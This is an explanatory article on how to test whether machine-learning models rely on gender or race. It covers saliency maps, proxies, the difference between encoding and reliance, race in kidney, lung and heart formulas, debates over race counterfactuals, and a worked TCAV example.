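# Gender and race as concepts in model explanations: testing whether a model relies on them, and the risks of the test

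## What it means to explain a prediction by gender or race

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each of several conditions. The network doesn't receive the patient's race, but the hospital wants to know whether race affected the reading anyway. The concern is reasonable because *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can recognise a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally cannot do. An earlier version of that paper, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), concluded that a model could misclassify every Black patient and a radiologist with the same images would have no way to notice.

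The hospital is asking for a *concept-based explanation*, a statement of how much a concept influenced a model's prediction. A *concept* is a property that people have a word for, such as "female" or "striped", as opposed to a single pixel, word or neuron. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for such explanations, argue that these explanations particularly suit decision-makers and end-users. A hospital board or a rejected job applicant asks about race rather than individual pixels.

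Gender and race are also *sensitive attributes*, traits for which unequal treatment is restricted by law or widely considered wrong. Neither is a simple physical quantity. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal construct and use the race that patients reported. Medical datasets usually record sex, while hiring studies signal gender through names and pronouns, so a result about sex may not hold for gender, or the reverse.

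### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network computes in stages, or *layers*. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights set during training, to produce new numbers. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its *activations*. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examines a network whose second-to-last layer produces 1,024 activations per image. The last layer computes a score for each condition as a weighted sum of these activations. None of them is labelled, so nobody can look up an entry for race and check its weight.

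A *gradient* is the rate at which an output changes when one number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. Many explanation methods use gradients on a trained model to find which numbers its output is sensitive to.

### Why pixel maps and word weights do not settle it

The usual picture accompanying a medical image model is a *saliency map*, which Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, defines as a heat map of the image regions that most influenced a classifier's output. Many of these maps are computed directly from gradients. If *h*(*x*) is the network's score for "pneumonia" on image *x*, the map shows the gradient of *h* with respect to each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

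Suppose the saliency map for one patient highlights the lower left lung. The map would look the same whether the network responded to fluid there, to a tissue feature that correlates with race, or to both. As Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a saliency map doesn't show how the model uses the information in the region it marks. Saliency maps also tend to highlight edges, so the maps for two competing diagnoses can be nearly identical.

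Race is harder to test because it has no particular place in the image. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the regions that saliency maps marked as important for recognising race, performance dropped, but the AUC stayed at 0.67 or above. (The *AUC* is the probability that a classifier scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Jaheen, working on mammograms, pointed out that a map can mark the tumour while the classifier relies on something else, and so measured reliance separately, by filling in the tumour with surrounding tissue and recording how far the score fell. This method works for a tumour, but not for race, because no single patch of an X-ray can be filled in to remove it.

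People also misread these maps, even in a setting that should favour the maps. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) built a case with a known answer in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced a way to measure a network's sensitivity to a concept from examples of it. They wrote a caption on each of a set of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set the caption always matched the picture; in others they replaced some or all of the captions with random words. A network trained on these pictures could rely on the picture, the caption or both, so they tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy held up, the network had been relying on the picture.

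They then showed saliency maps to 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Each person completed six tasks for a single network, covering every combination of three object classes and two kinds of map. In each task, participants saw four images with their maps, rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture and the caption each were to the model, and stated their confidence. The maps correctly conveyed which of the two mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference or chose the less important of the two. Those who were wrong were about as likely to be very confident as those who were right. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right answer, the other kind did not.

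The participants were not radiologists, and the study covered only two mapping methods, so the 52% may not hold for other people or methods. But a caption is visible and in a fixed place, which makes it about as easy a target as a map could have, whereas race in an X-ray is neither visible nor in one place. Evidence from clinicians is more mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals judged explanations. Heat maps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on clinicians' decisions was less clear. Several studies of concept-based and example-based explanations found improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call these studies as a whole methodologically fragile.

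Maps can help answer the hospital's question when they are pooled and compared across networks. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) divided images into regions, ranked the regions by importance in each map, and pooled the ranks over a whole test set. They did this for three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. If the audited network's ranking resembles the sex predictor's more than the balanced network would lead one to expect, that is evidence that the audited network relies on sex, though they acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. The concept of sex comes from the labels used to train the sex predictor, not from the pixels alone.

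For text, the counterpart of a saliency map is a list of weighted words, and it has much the same problem. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at two hospitals and trained models to predict the patient's race from the remaining text. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, while 42 physicians given redacted notes could not predict race accurately. References to bruising and redness were among the words that pointed to White patients. If the explanation of a treatment model put a large weight on "bruising", a reader could not tell from the weight whether the model responded to an injury or to the patient's race.

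"Bruising" is a *proxy* here, a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute. Names, postcodes and past medical spending are more familiar proxies. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people notice bias that works through a proxy. Participants judged loan applicants with the help of a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to its prediction. When the profile listed gender, this explanation helped people notice the unfairness. When the profile instead listed the applicant's university, and the model penalised applicants from women's colleges, the explanation did not help. In both cases, it made people more likely to accept the biased predictions.

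### Error rates and groups

One alternative to explaining a model's predictions is to compare outcomes across groups, using two rates. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of people without it whom the model flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which a person counts as flagged. A *group disparity* is a difference between groups in such rates, or in the decisions that follow from them.

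Glocker and colleagues set one threshold for all patients, so that the overall false positive rate was 20%, and then looked at each group separately. For the model's "no finding" output, which means a healthy scan, a false positive is an ill patient labelled healthy. In one large dataset, the model made this error on 25% of scans from ill Black patients and 19% of scans from ill White patients. The true positive rate was also higher for Black patients, 80% against 75%, so the model was more likely to return "no finding" for Black patients whether they were healthy or ill.

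This gap doesn't show that the model relied on race, because the groups in the test data also differed in age and in how common each disease was. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set to even out these differences, the false positive rates came to 21% and 20%, so most of the gap had come from who was in the test set. Equal rates wouldn't show that a model ignores race either, since it could rely on race in ways that cancel out. Some gaps are large enough to matter to patients whatever their cause. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared how often a chest X-ray model missed a condition in women and in men. The rates differed by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

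### Four questions

Much of the confusion about whether a model "knows" or "uses" race comes from running four questions together.

1. *Is the attribute in the input?* In the hospital, the file has no race field, but the image carries traces of race. In hiring, the CV has no name, but it lists Tamil among the applicant's languages.
2. *Do the model's activations encode it?* In the hospital, a simple classifier can tell Black from White patients using only the disease model's activations. In hiring, one can tell women from men using only the activations of the CV screener.
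3. *Does the output depend on it?* In the hospital, the pneumonia score moves when the race information changes and nothing else does. In hiring, the salary estimate rises when "Ms." becomes "Mr."
4. *Is that dependence wrong?* In the hospital, the model passes over an ill patient because of race. In hiring, it suggests lower pay for the same work history.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the next is yes. Deleting a field rarely removes the attribute from the input. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) showed this with CVs written for Singapore job advertisements. The CVs had no names, but they included languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of particular ethnic groups. Language models asked to guess the applicant's ethnicity scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. For one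 model, removing the other markers made little difference to this score, but removing the languages as well lowered it to 0.130. The models were guessing ethnicity on request, so the result does not establish that they infer it while scoring a CV.

Most arguments go wrong when they infer that a model uses an attribute because it encodes it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze its weights, and trained only a new last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86, so the activations *encoded* race, meaning that one could predict race from them. Glocker and colleagues explain why this does not establish *reliance*, which means that the output would change if the attribute, or the information about it inside the model, changed. Two tasks can draw on the same activations and weight them differently. For example, points on a page might be blue or orange, and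 also crosses or circles. The same two coordinates may be enough to separate the colours along one line and the shapes along another, even if colour doesn't help to predict shape. Similarly, a disease score may ignore race even though a classifier can be trained to predict race from the same activations.

To test whether a model uses gender or race, researchers change that attribute in the input and check whether the output changes. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five older language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, male and female versions of 2,484 CVs with identical work history, education and skills. Average salary estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions, depending on the model and the recruiter role it was playing. The versions differed in descriptive wording ("decisive" for men, "empathetic" for women) as well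 as in name, title and pronouns. When the wording was held fixed, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, and in one of four playing a senior expert. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports a similar experiment in medicine, in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received 286 cases under eight combinations of race and sex. Accuracy differed significantly between groups in ten comparisons with basic prompts, and in none when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

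Whether a model is wrong to use gender or race depends partly on facts and partly on a judgement about what counts as a fault, which measuring the model can't settle. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, 2026) gives an example involving age. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. If removing age from a model's activations makes it worse at finding glaucoma, the model may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, which would be unfair to healthy older patients. Or the signs of age and disease may simply overlap, in which case the removal also removed valid medical evidence. To distinguish these explanations, Sharma compares ill and healthy patients of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. In these comparisons, across retinal photographs and chest X-rays, the loss from removing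 age and sex was too small for the test to detect, which points to the unfair explanation. In the hiring case, biology can't justify the model's use of gender or race, because the qualifications were identical by design.

| Question | Kind of test | Where it comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attribute in the input? | Check for a recorded field; train a separate classifier to predict the attribute from the inputs | Testing whether medical image models use the race and sex they encode |
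| Do the activations encode it? | Freeze the model and train a simple classifier on its activations | Testing whether medical image models use the race and sex they encode; Finding and removing the attribute inside the model |
| Does the output depend on it? | Measure sensitivity to the concept; change the attribute in the input; remove it from the activations | Measuring reliance from examples of a concept; Changing the attribute in the input and comparing the outputs; Finding and removing the attribute inside the model |
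| Is that dependence wrong? | Set a standard beforehand, then compare matched people and group error rates against it | Deciding when the use of sex or race is a fault; What a finding of reliance says about fairness |

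## Deciding when the use of sex or race is a fault

Before the hospital tests whether its model's pneumonia score depends on race, it should decide whether such dependence would be acceptable, because the test can't settle that. Otherwise, people can interpret the result to suit what they already want, either looking for a medical reason for the dependence so they can keep the model or calling it bias so they can drop it.

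Sometimes a model ought to use sex. A model that predicts whether a patient is pregnant would be worse for everyone if it ignored sex. But the field marked "sex" is a proxy for whether the patient has a uterus, and a transgender man may be able to become pregnant while his record lists him as male. Using sex is legitimate here, but returning a probability near zero for every record marked male is a fault, because the hospital may then miss his pregnancy.

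Hiring is close to the opposite case, because gender is not a proxy for any job-related fact when candidates' qualifications match. US courts have asked a similar question about race. According to Phenomenal World (2019), the ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* depended on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

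Heart disease falls in between. Men and women of the same age have heart attacks at different rates, so the calculators doctors use to decide who should take preventive drugs have separate equations for each sex. Using sex this way seems reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it seems much less reasonable for a model in an emergency room to give a woman's chest pain a lower risk score because heart attacks are rarer in women, when her blood test and heart tracing are available.

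Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, make a similar distinction for language models that read patient records. Fibroids, which are growths in the uterus, are more common in the Black population, so race affects how many cases a clinic should expect. But they asked the models whether a particular patient's notes contained evidence of fibroids, and that answer should come from the notes. They also don't want to remove all influence of race, because forcing a model to flag every group at the same rate could make it ignore relevant clinical features.

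### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors used race openly in the standard estimate of kidney function for about two decades. Kidneys filter creatinine, a waste product of muscle, out of the blood. The filtration rate is hard to measure directly, so doctors estimate it from the creatinine level, age and sex. This estimate is called the *eGFR* (estimated glomerular filtration rate), and a higher number means healthier kidneys.

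In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) trace the race term to an equation published in 1999. Its developers justified the term by saying that Black people have more muscle on average, which Obayemi and colleagues call a misconception unsupported by evidence. The equation raised every Black patient's estimate by 21%. Later versions raised it by 16%, or by 8% when they also used a second blood marker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the studies behind the adjustment included few Black patients.

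The medical paper *Evaluating the impact of donor eGFR and HLA-DR mismatch on graft survival* gives the 2009 equation in full. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it reduces to:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, the equation gives an eGFR of 18.6 if he is not Black and 21.5 if he is. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at an eGFR of 20 or below, so of two men with this same blood test, only the one who was not Black qualified. The equation that replaced this one in 2021 has no race term and gives both men 19.7. The estimate for the man who is not Black rose slightly because the developers also changed the other numbers in the equation.

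The 2021 equation still uses sex, and gives a woman of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6 a result of 14.8. The usual justification for including sex is that women have less muscle on average. Doctors once gave the same kind of reason for the race term, so a rule against all group terms would remove both. Anyone who wants to keep only one has to argue from evidence about how well established the average difference is, how closely the category tracks it, and what happens to people who differ from their group's average.

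The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020 on the use of race in estimating kidney function, and the next year it recommended removing race. Obayemi and colleagues describe a dispute in which each side accused the other of being unscientific. Some saw removal as a concession to campaigners, while others objected that a yes-or-no race variable ignored both ancestry and social circumstances. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US waiting list, banned race-based estimates from July 2022. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* explains that patients already on the list had no way to recover the waiting time they had lost, so from January 2023 the network required transplant centres to restore it.

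The effects were large for some patients. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues studied 181,314 transplant candidates, and HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* reports that 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time by June 2025. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) gives the median gain as 1.7 years and links the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates in the short term. The policy was not assigned at random, so something else may explain part of that increase. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 7,484 of the patients who gained time received a kidney during the study, though some would have received one anyway.

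Changing the formula did not help everyone the old one had delayed. At one Chicago transplant centre, Obayemi and colleagues found 274 Black patients who were candidates for extra time. Only 109 received any, gaining 2.7 years on average. Another 104 missed out because the centre could not find the old laboratory results needed to prove their case.

The case against removing the race term mainly concerns treatments that require healthy kidneys. Many cancer drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so doctors lower the dose or exclude a patient from a trial when the eGFR is too low. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation by Casal and colleagues that recalculated eGFR without the race term for 340 Black patients from early-stage cancer trials. Depending on the drug, the number of patients who would be ineligible or need a dose adjustment rose by 61%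 to 163%. Losing access to a drug or receiving too little of it would be a serious harm to these patients if the lower estimates are wrong, but if they are right, the old formula had been exposing the patients to overdoses. The effect in practice is probably smaller than in the simulation, which deleted the race term from the 2009 equation instead of using the 2021 equation, which gives somewhat higher estimates.

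In a general population, the same change may hardly matter. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* applied the old and new equations to 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The new equation lowered estimates of kidney function for African Surinamese and Ghanaian participants, and modestly increased the share of them classified as having kidney disease. But overall, the two equations classified almost everyone the same way, and heart-risk scores that included kidney disease were virtually identical. Most people in such a population are far from any threshold, unlike patients waiting for a transplant.

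### Race in lung and heart formulas

To test lung function, a patient blows into a spirometer, and the doctor compares the volume of air with a reference value for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. The idea that Black people naturally have smaller lungs goes back to the nineteenth century, when Samuel Cartwright, a physician who defended slavery, reported measurements of enslaved people. Modern spirometers had a race adjustment built in, which in the United States commonly lowered the reference value for Black patients by 10% to 15%.

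Suppose two patients each blow out 3.0 litres and the unadjusted reference is 4.0 litres. The first patient's result is 75% of the expected value, below the traditional cut-off of 80%. If the second patient is Black and the spirometer lowers the reference by 15%, to 3.4 litres, the same breath is 88% of the expected value and looks normal. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society recommended a single reference for everyone.

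Black Americans may have lower average lung volumes partly because of polluted air, poverty and childhood illness. If so, a race-specific reference treats the damage as normal and hides it from the doctor. This is a stronger argument for removing race than "race is not biological". But removing it can also hurt individual patients. A lower score can help someone get a diagnosis or disability payments, but it can also disqualify someone from working as a firefighter or having an operation for lung cancer. A tester therefore can't call a change in the score good or bad without knowing what decision the score will be used for.

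Heart-risk equations changed in a similar way. The standard US calculator from 2013 had separate equations for Black and White adults. The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, published in 2023, dropped race, remained separate for men and women, and added an optional measure of deprivation in the patient's postcode area. This measure replaces race with one of the things race may have stood for. With it, scores can still differ between racial groups through postcode, and somebody has to decide whether to allow that.

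### What the category stands for

"Race" in a dataset can mean the identity that people report, their ancestry, how they look to others, or the discrimination they have been exposed to. These meanings overlap, but they lead to different tests. A gene variant that affects how the body handles a drug is linked to ancestry. A recruiter reacts to a face or a name. Harm from living beside a motorway depends on where a person could afford, or was allowed, to live.

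The same label can also cover different populations in different studies. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* notes that the Black participants in one major kidney project were African Americans, while another project recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo. There is no obvious reason to expect a multiplier estimated from the first group to fit the second.

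*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) proposed studying perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. A researcher can't change an applicant's race, but can change what an employer believes about it. The effect is measured from the moment the employer forms that belief, and everything that happened to the applicant earlier is held fixed. This approach fits a CV screener well but the chest X-ray model poorly, because nobody knows which features of the image carry the information about race, or whether they come from the patient's body, the machine or the clinic.

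### Can race change while everything else stays fixed?

The usual test of discrimination changes a person's race or sex and holds everything else fixed. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) and *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argue that changing only race or sex may not have a clear meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann start from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and it vanished within individual departments. The computer scientist Judea Pearl analysed the case with a diagram in which sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department. On this view, a researcher tests for discrimination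 by holding the department fixed, changing the applicant's sex, and checking whether the decision changes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to this method.

1. The method assumes that sex is one thing and choice of department another, so that a researcher can change either and leave the other as it was. The technical name for this assumption is *modularity*.
2. Race and sex are social statuses, which consist partly of shared expectations, institutions and patterns in how people live. They are more than bodily traits.
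3. Some of the features that a researcher holds fixed are therefore parts of the category, and not separate effects of it. Going to Mass, for example, is part of what Catholicism is. If every Catholic attended a synagogue on Saturday instead, it would be odd to say that "Catholic" still meant the same thing. In the same way, the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it currently means to be a man or a woman.
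4. If a researcher changes such a part, the category may no longer mean what it did, so the result may not describe race or sex as they exist now.
5. If a researcher instead strips away all of these parts, only a bodily mark such as skin colour remains. But a bare mark can't explain why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps cruel, but society has no reason to protect earlobes by law.

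They conclude that a difference in outcomes can't by itself establish discrimination. The researcher also needs an account of what the category is and a moral view of how its members should be treated.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is persuasive for neighbourhood or choice of subject but much less so for a creatinine level. That step also concerns society as a whole. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can describe an individual Catholic who never goes to Mass and see how an employer reacts, but they object to reading that reaction as the effect of Catholicism alone. Their later paper, *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), says outright that tests of discrimination are possible, provided that researchers state their theory of race and their theory of fair treatment. Their objection is therefore to how researchers state the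 experiment's result, not to the experiment itself.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, had already offered a way to keep such experiments while accepting that race is a social construct. They treat race as a collection of elements. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, reproduces a passage that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among them. Nobody can change all the elements together, but a researcher can change one, such as a name or a dialect, and measure the effect. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes each element works the same way when separated from the rest. A dialect, for example, may affect employers only because of its connection with the other elements.

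### A swapped name in a CV

The best-known test of this kind is an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, published in 2004. They sent employers fictional CVs with randomly assigned names, such as Emily or Greg on some and Lakisha or Jamal on others, and the names affected how often employers called back. On Sen and Wasow's account, the experiment changed one element of race, the name, and measured its effect. This account has the advantage of attributing the effect only to what the researchers changed.

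Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that Bertrand and Mullainathan did not pick names at random. They used birth records and a survey, and left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents didn't see them as Black names, even though Black parents chose them disproportionately often. The names mattered because employers would infer race from them. Weinberger therefore calls a name a *signal* of race rather than a part of it. Similarly, someone could test whether buyers value authenticity by listing a genuine painting as a forgery. The painting would still be genuine, but a drop in price would show that authenticity matters to buyers.

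Kohler-Hausmann also thinks that experiments with names can provide evidence of discrimination, but for a different reason. On this view, race changes how an employer reads the rest of a CV, so the two CVs are not identical apart from race. After a long history of segregation and neglect of Black schools, an employer may attach less value to the same high-school diploma when the applicant has a Black name. The experiment is convincing because most people think that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment anyway. That agreement is missing in Kohler-Hausmann's second example, in which a man and a woman with the same CV apply for jobs, both wearing the same skirt. If the man gets fewer offers, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what people think employers may expect men and women to wear.

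Descriptive wording raised the same problem in the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues. A tester should change the wording along with the name if they regard gendered self-description as part of gender, but hold it fixed if they regard it as a separate fact about the applicant. Running the comparison both ways, as Keita and colleagues did, shows how much the result depends on this choice.

Names also signal class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite studies in which Black names affected people's beliefs about an applicant's income and criminal record. Suppose that a CV screener gives an applicant named Lakisha a lower score because it predicts from her name that she is poor. Sen and Wasow's approach would treat class as another component of race and vary it separately, for instance by comparing Black names that suggest different incomes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask why the researcher wants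 to remove class from the effect. Either the researcher thinks that ideas about class aren't part of how people perceive race, which the evidence contradicts, or the researcher thinks that acting on those ideas is acceptable and should say so. Weinberger concedes that changing a signal can't settle where the boundary between race and class lies.

The dispute makes little difference in hiring. An employer has no good reason to guess at poverty or a criminal record from a name, so the screener's behaviour is a fault whichever label it gets. The dispute matters more when one of the routes is acceptable. A lender, for example, may use an applicant's income, so the tester has to decide whether to hold income fixed, and that decision can change the result.

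Weinberger notes that changing the applicant's name works as a test only if the employer can't tell the applicant's race from a neighbourhood or a college. With the Singapore CVs in the previous section, language models could guess ethnicity from the languages an applicant spoke. If a tester swaps a Tamil name for a Chinese one but leaves Tamil in the list of languages, an unchanged score is weak evidence that the model ignores ethnicity.

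When many signals convey gender or race, there may be no natural point at which a tester should stop changing them. Weinberger describes a play that restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with the genders reversed, in which the actors copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the original, and some asked why he smiled so much. We can't easily conclude from this that voters had not held Clinton's gender against her, because people read a smile differently on a man. A fairer comparison might have changed the smile too, then the voice and the jokes. Weinberger concludes that these tests make most sense when a few separate signals carry the information, as on a CV, and lose their meaning as the number of signals grows. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* goes further and recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause at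 all, because race often violates the conditions for drawing causal conclusions. A tester who accepts this can still report what the model did when the name was changed.

### People who fit neither box

Most tests use two values, such as Black and White or male and female, often for practical reasons. Ahsan and Wallace, for example, kept only patients who reported being Black or White because their dataset had too few from other groups. But a result from two groups provides little evidence about anyone else, and calling it "the effect of race" obscures this.

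A formula that allows only two values for race or sex can give the wrong result for a person who fits neither. Under the 2009 kidney equation, a man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.6 and one Black parent had an eGFR of 21.5 if he was recorded as Black and 18.6 if he wasn't. The equation had no value in between, and he could join the transplant queue only with the lower result. The sex term still creates this problem. At the same age and creatinine level, the 2021 equation gives a transgender or non-binary patient 19.7 if recorded as male and 14.8 if recorded as female. Hormone treatment can change how much muscle a person has, so both numbers may be wrong.

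A two-valued category can also make a social division look like a natural one. When a formula multiplies its estimate of kidney function by 1.159 for Black patients, race looks like a property of the kidney, as age does. A model test can encourage the same mistake if it reports a single quantity called "race" without saying who assigned the labels or what they recorded.

It is better to keep the categories and say what they leave out, because without them nobody could have counted the patients whose care the kidney formula delayed. The tester should report how many people had no usable label, include more groups where there are enough people, and not apply the result to groups outside the test.

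### What to write down before testing

A tester can settle most of these questions in a short written statement with four parts. The table gives two examples. The numbers in the last row are illustrations, and the hospital or employer would have to choose its own.

| Part | Chest X-ray model | CV screener |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Race, as patients reported it; Black and White patients only | Gender, as man or woman; no claim about non-binary applicants |
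| Component | Whatever in the image allows a classifier to predict race | Name, title and pronouns; descriptive wording in a separate comparison |
| Allowed pathways | Visible signs of the disease, even if the disease is more common in one group | None, when qualifications are the same |
| Size that matters | One extra missed case per 1,000 ill patients in either group | A gap of 0.5% in suggested salary, or any consistent change in who gets an interview |

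The third row needs the most argument because it contains the moral judgement. For the X-ray model, the hospital has to decide whether the model may raise a patient's score because a disease is more common in that patient's racial group. Under the rule in the table, the model may respond to signs of disease in the image but may not use race to fill in what the image doesn't show. Another hospital might allow this use of race for a screening programme, where the score only decides who gets a second look. Either way, the statement should give the reason, so that a doctor or patient who disagrees can challenge it.

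Wherever possible, the tester should define the effect size that matters in terms of changed decisions. Raising an eGFR by 16% makes little difference to someone with healthy kidneys, but it can make someone near the transplant threshold lose years of waiting time. An average over all patients would mix these two groups. The tester should also check that there are enough cases to detect an effect of the chosen size. If a hospital cares about one missed case in 1,000 but tests the model on 200 patients, finding no difference is almost no evidence that the effect is absent.

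## Measuring reliance from examples of a concept

After deciding what would count as a fault, a tester needs a way to measure whether the model relies on the attribute. Kim and colleagues proposed one in the same paper as the caption experiment. The tester collects examples of the concept, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other images, and checks whether moving the activations in that direction raises the score for a class. The direction is a *concept activation vector*, and the method is usually called TCAV, for "testing with concept activation vectors".

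The method works on a finished network without retraining it, and the examples don't have to come from the training data. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures of each concept from an image search were enough. They suggest using the method for gender and protected groups, since labelled collections of faces already exist.

### The method step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether "female" matters to a network's score for the class "apron".

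1. Collect photographs of women and a comparison set, such as randomly chosen photographs.
2. Choose one layer of the network, run both sets through it, and record the activations. Each photograph becomes a point with as many coordinates as the layer has neurons.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of points apart. It places a flat boundary between them, which is a line if the layer has two neurons and a plane if it has three.
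4. Take the vector perpendicular to the boundary that points towards the photographs of women, and scale it to length 1. This *normal vector*, **v**, is the concept activation vector.
5. Take photographs of aprons. For each photograph *x*, compute how fast the apron score changes as the activations move along **v**. This rate is the *directional derivative*, *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · **v**. Here *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations, *h* for the rest of the network up to the apron score, and ∇*h* for the gradient of that score. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
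6. Report the share of apron photographs for which *S* is above zero.

If the share is close to 1, a small move towards "female" raises the apron score for nearly every apron photograph. If it is close to 0.5, the move raises the score about as often as it lowers it. The accuracy of the classifier in step 3 is evidence only about whether the activations encode gender. Steps 5 and 6 are meant to measure reliance, because they take into account what the rest of the network does with the activations.

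### One score worked by hand

Suppose the layer has two neurons, with activations *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the classifier labels a photograph "female" when 3*a*₁ + 4*a*₂ is above 24. The vector (3, 4) is perpendicular to this boundary, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives **v** = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose also that the rest of the network computes the apron score as *h* = *a*₁*a*₂ − 5*a*₂. The gradient of this score is (*a*₂, *a*₁ − 5), so *S* = 0.6*a*₂ + 0.8(*a*₁ − 5). The table gives the result for five apron photographs.

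| Photograph | Activations | Gradient | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| 2 | (6, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| 3 | (5, 3) | (3, 0) | 1.8 + 0 = 1.8 |
| 4 | (4, 1.5) | (1.5, −1) | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| 5 | (3, 2) | (2, −2) | 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4 |

*S* is positive for four of the five photographs, so the concept score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of *S*, so photograph 4, whose apron score hardly changes, counts as much as photograph 1. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that gender accounts for 80% of the prediction.

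Photograph 4 also makes the concept score sensitive to the choice of comparison images. With a different set, the vector might have been (0.53, 0.85). *S* for photograph 4 would then be about −0.06, and the concept score would drop to 0.6 without any change to the network.

### Repeated runs and relative vectors

Any two sets of images produce a vector, even if it is meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random comparison images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, and discard the concept if it doesn't. In one layer of a network, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" in the class "zebra".

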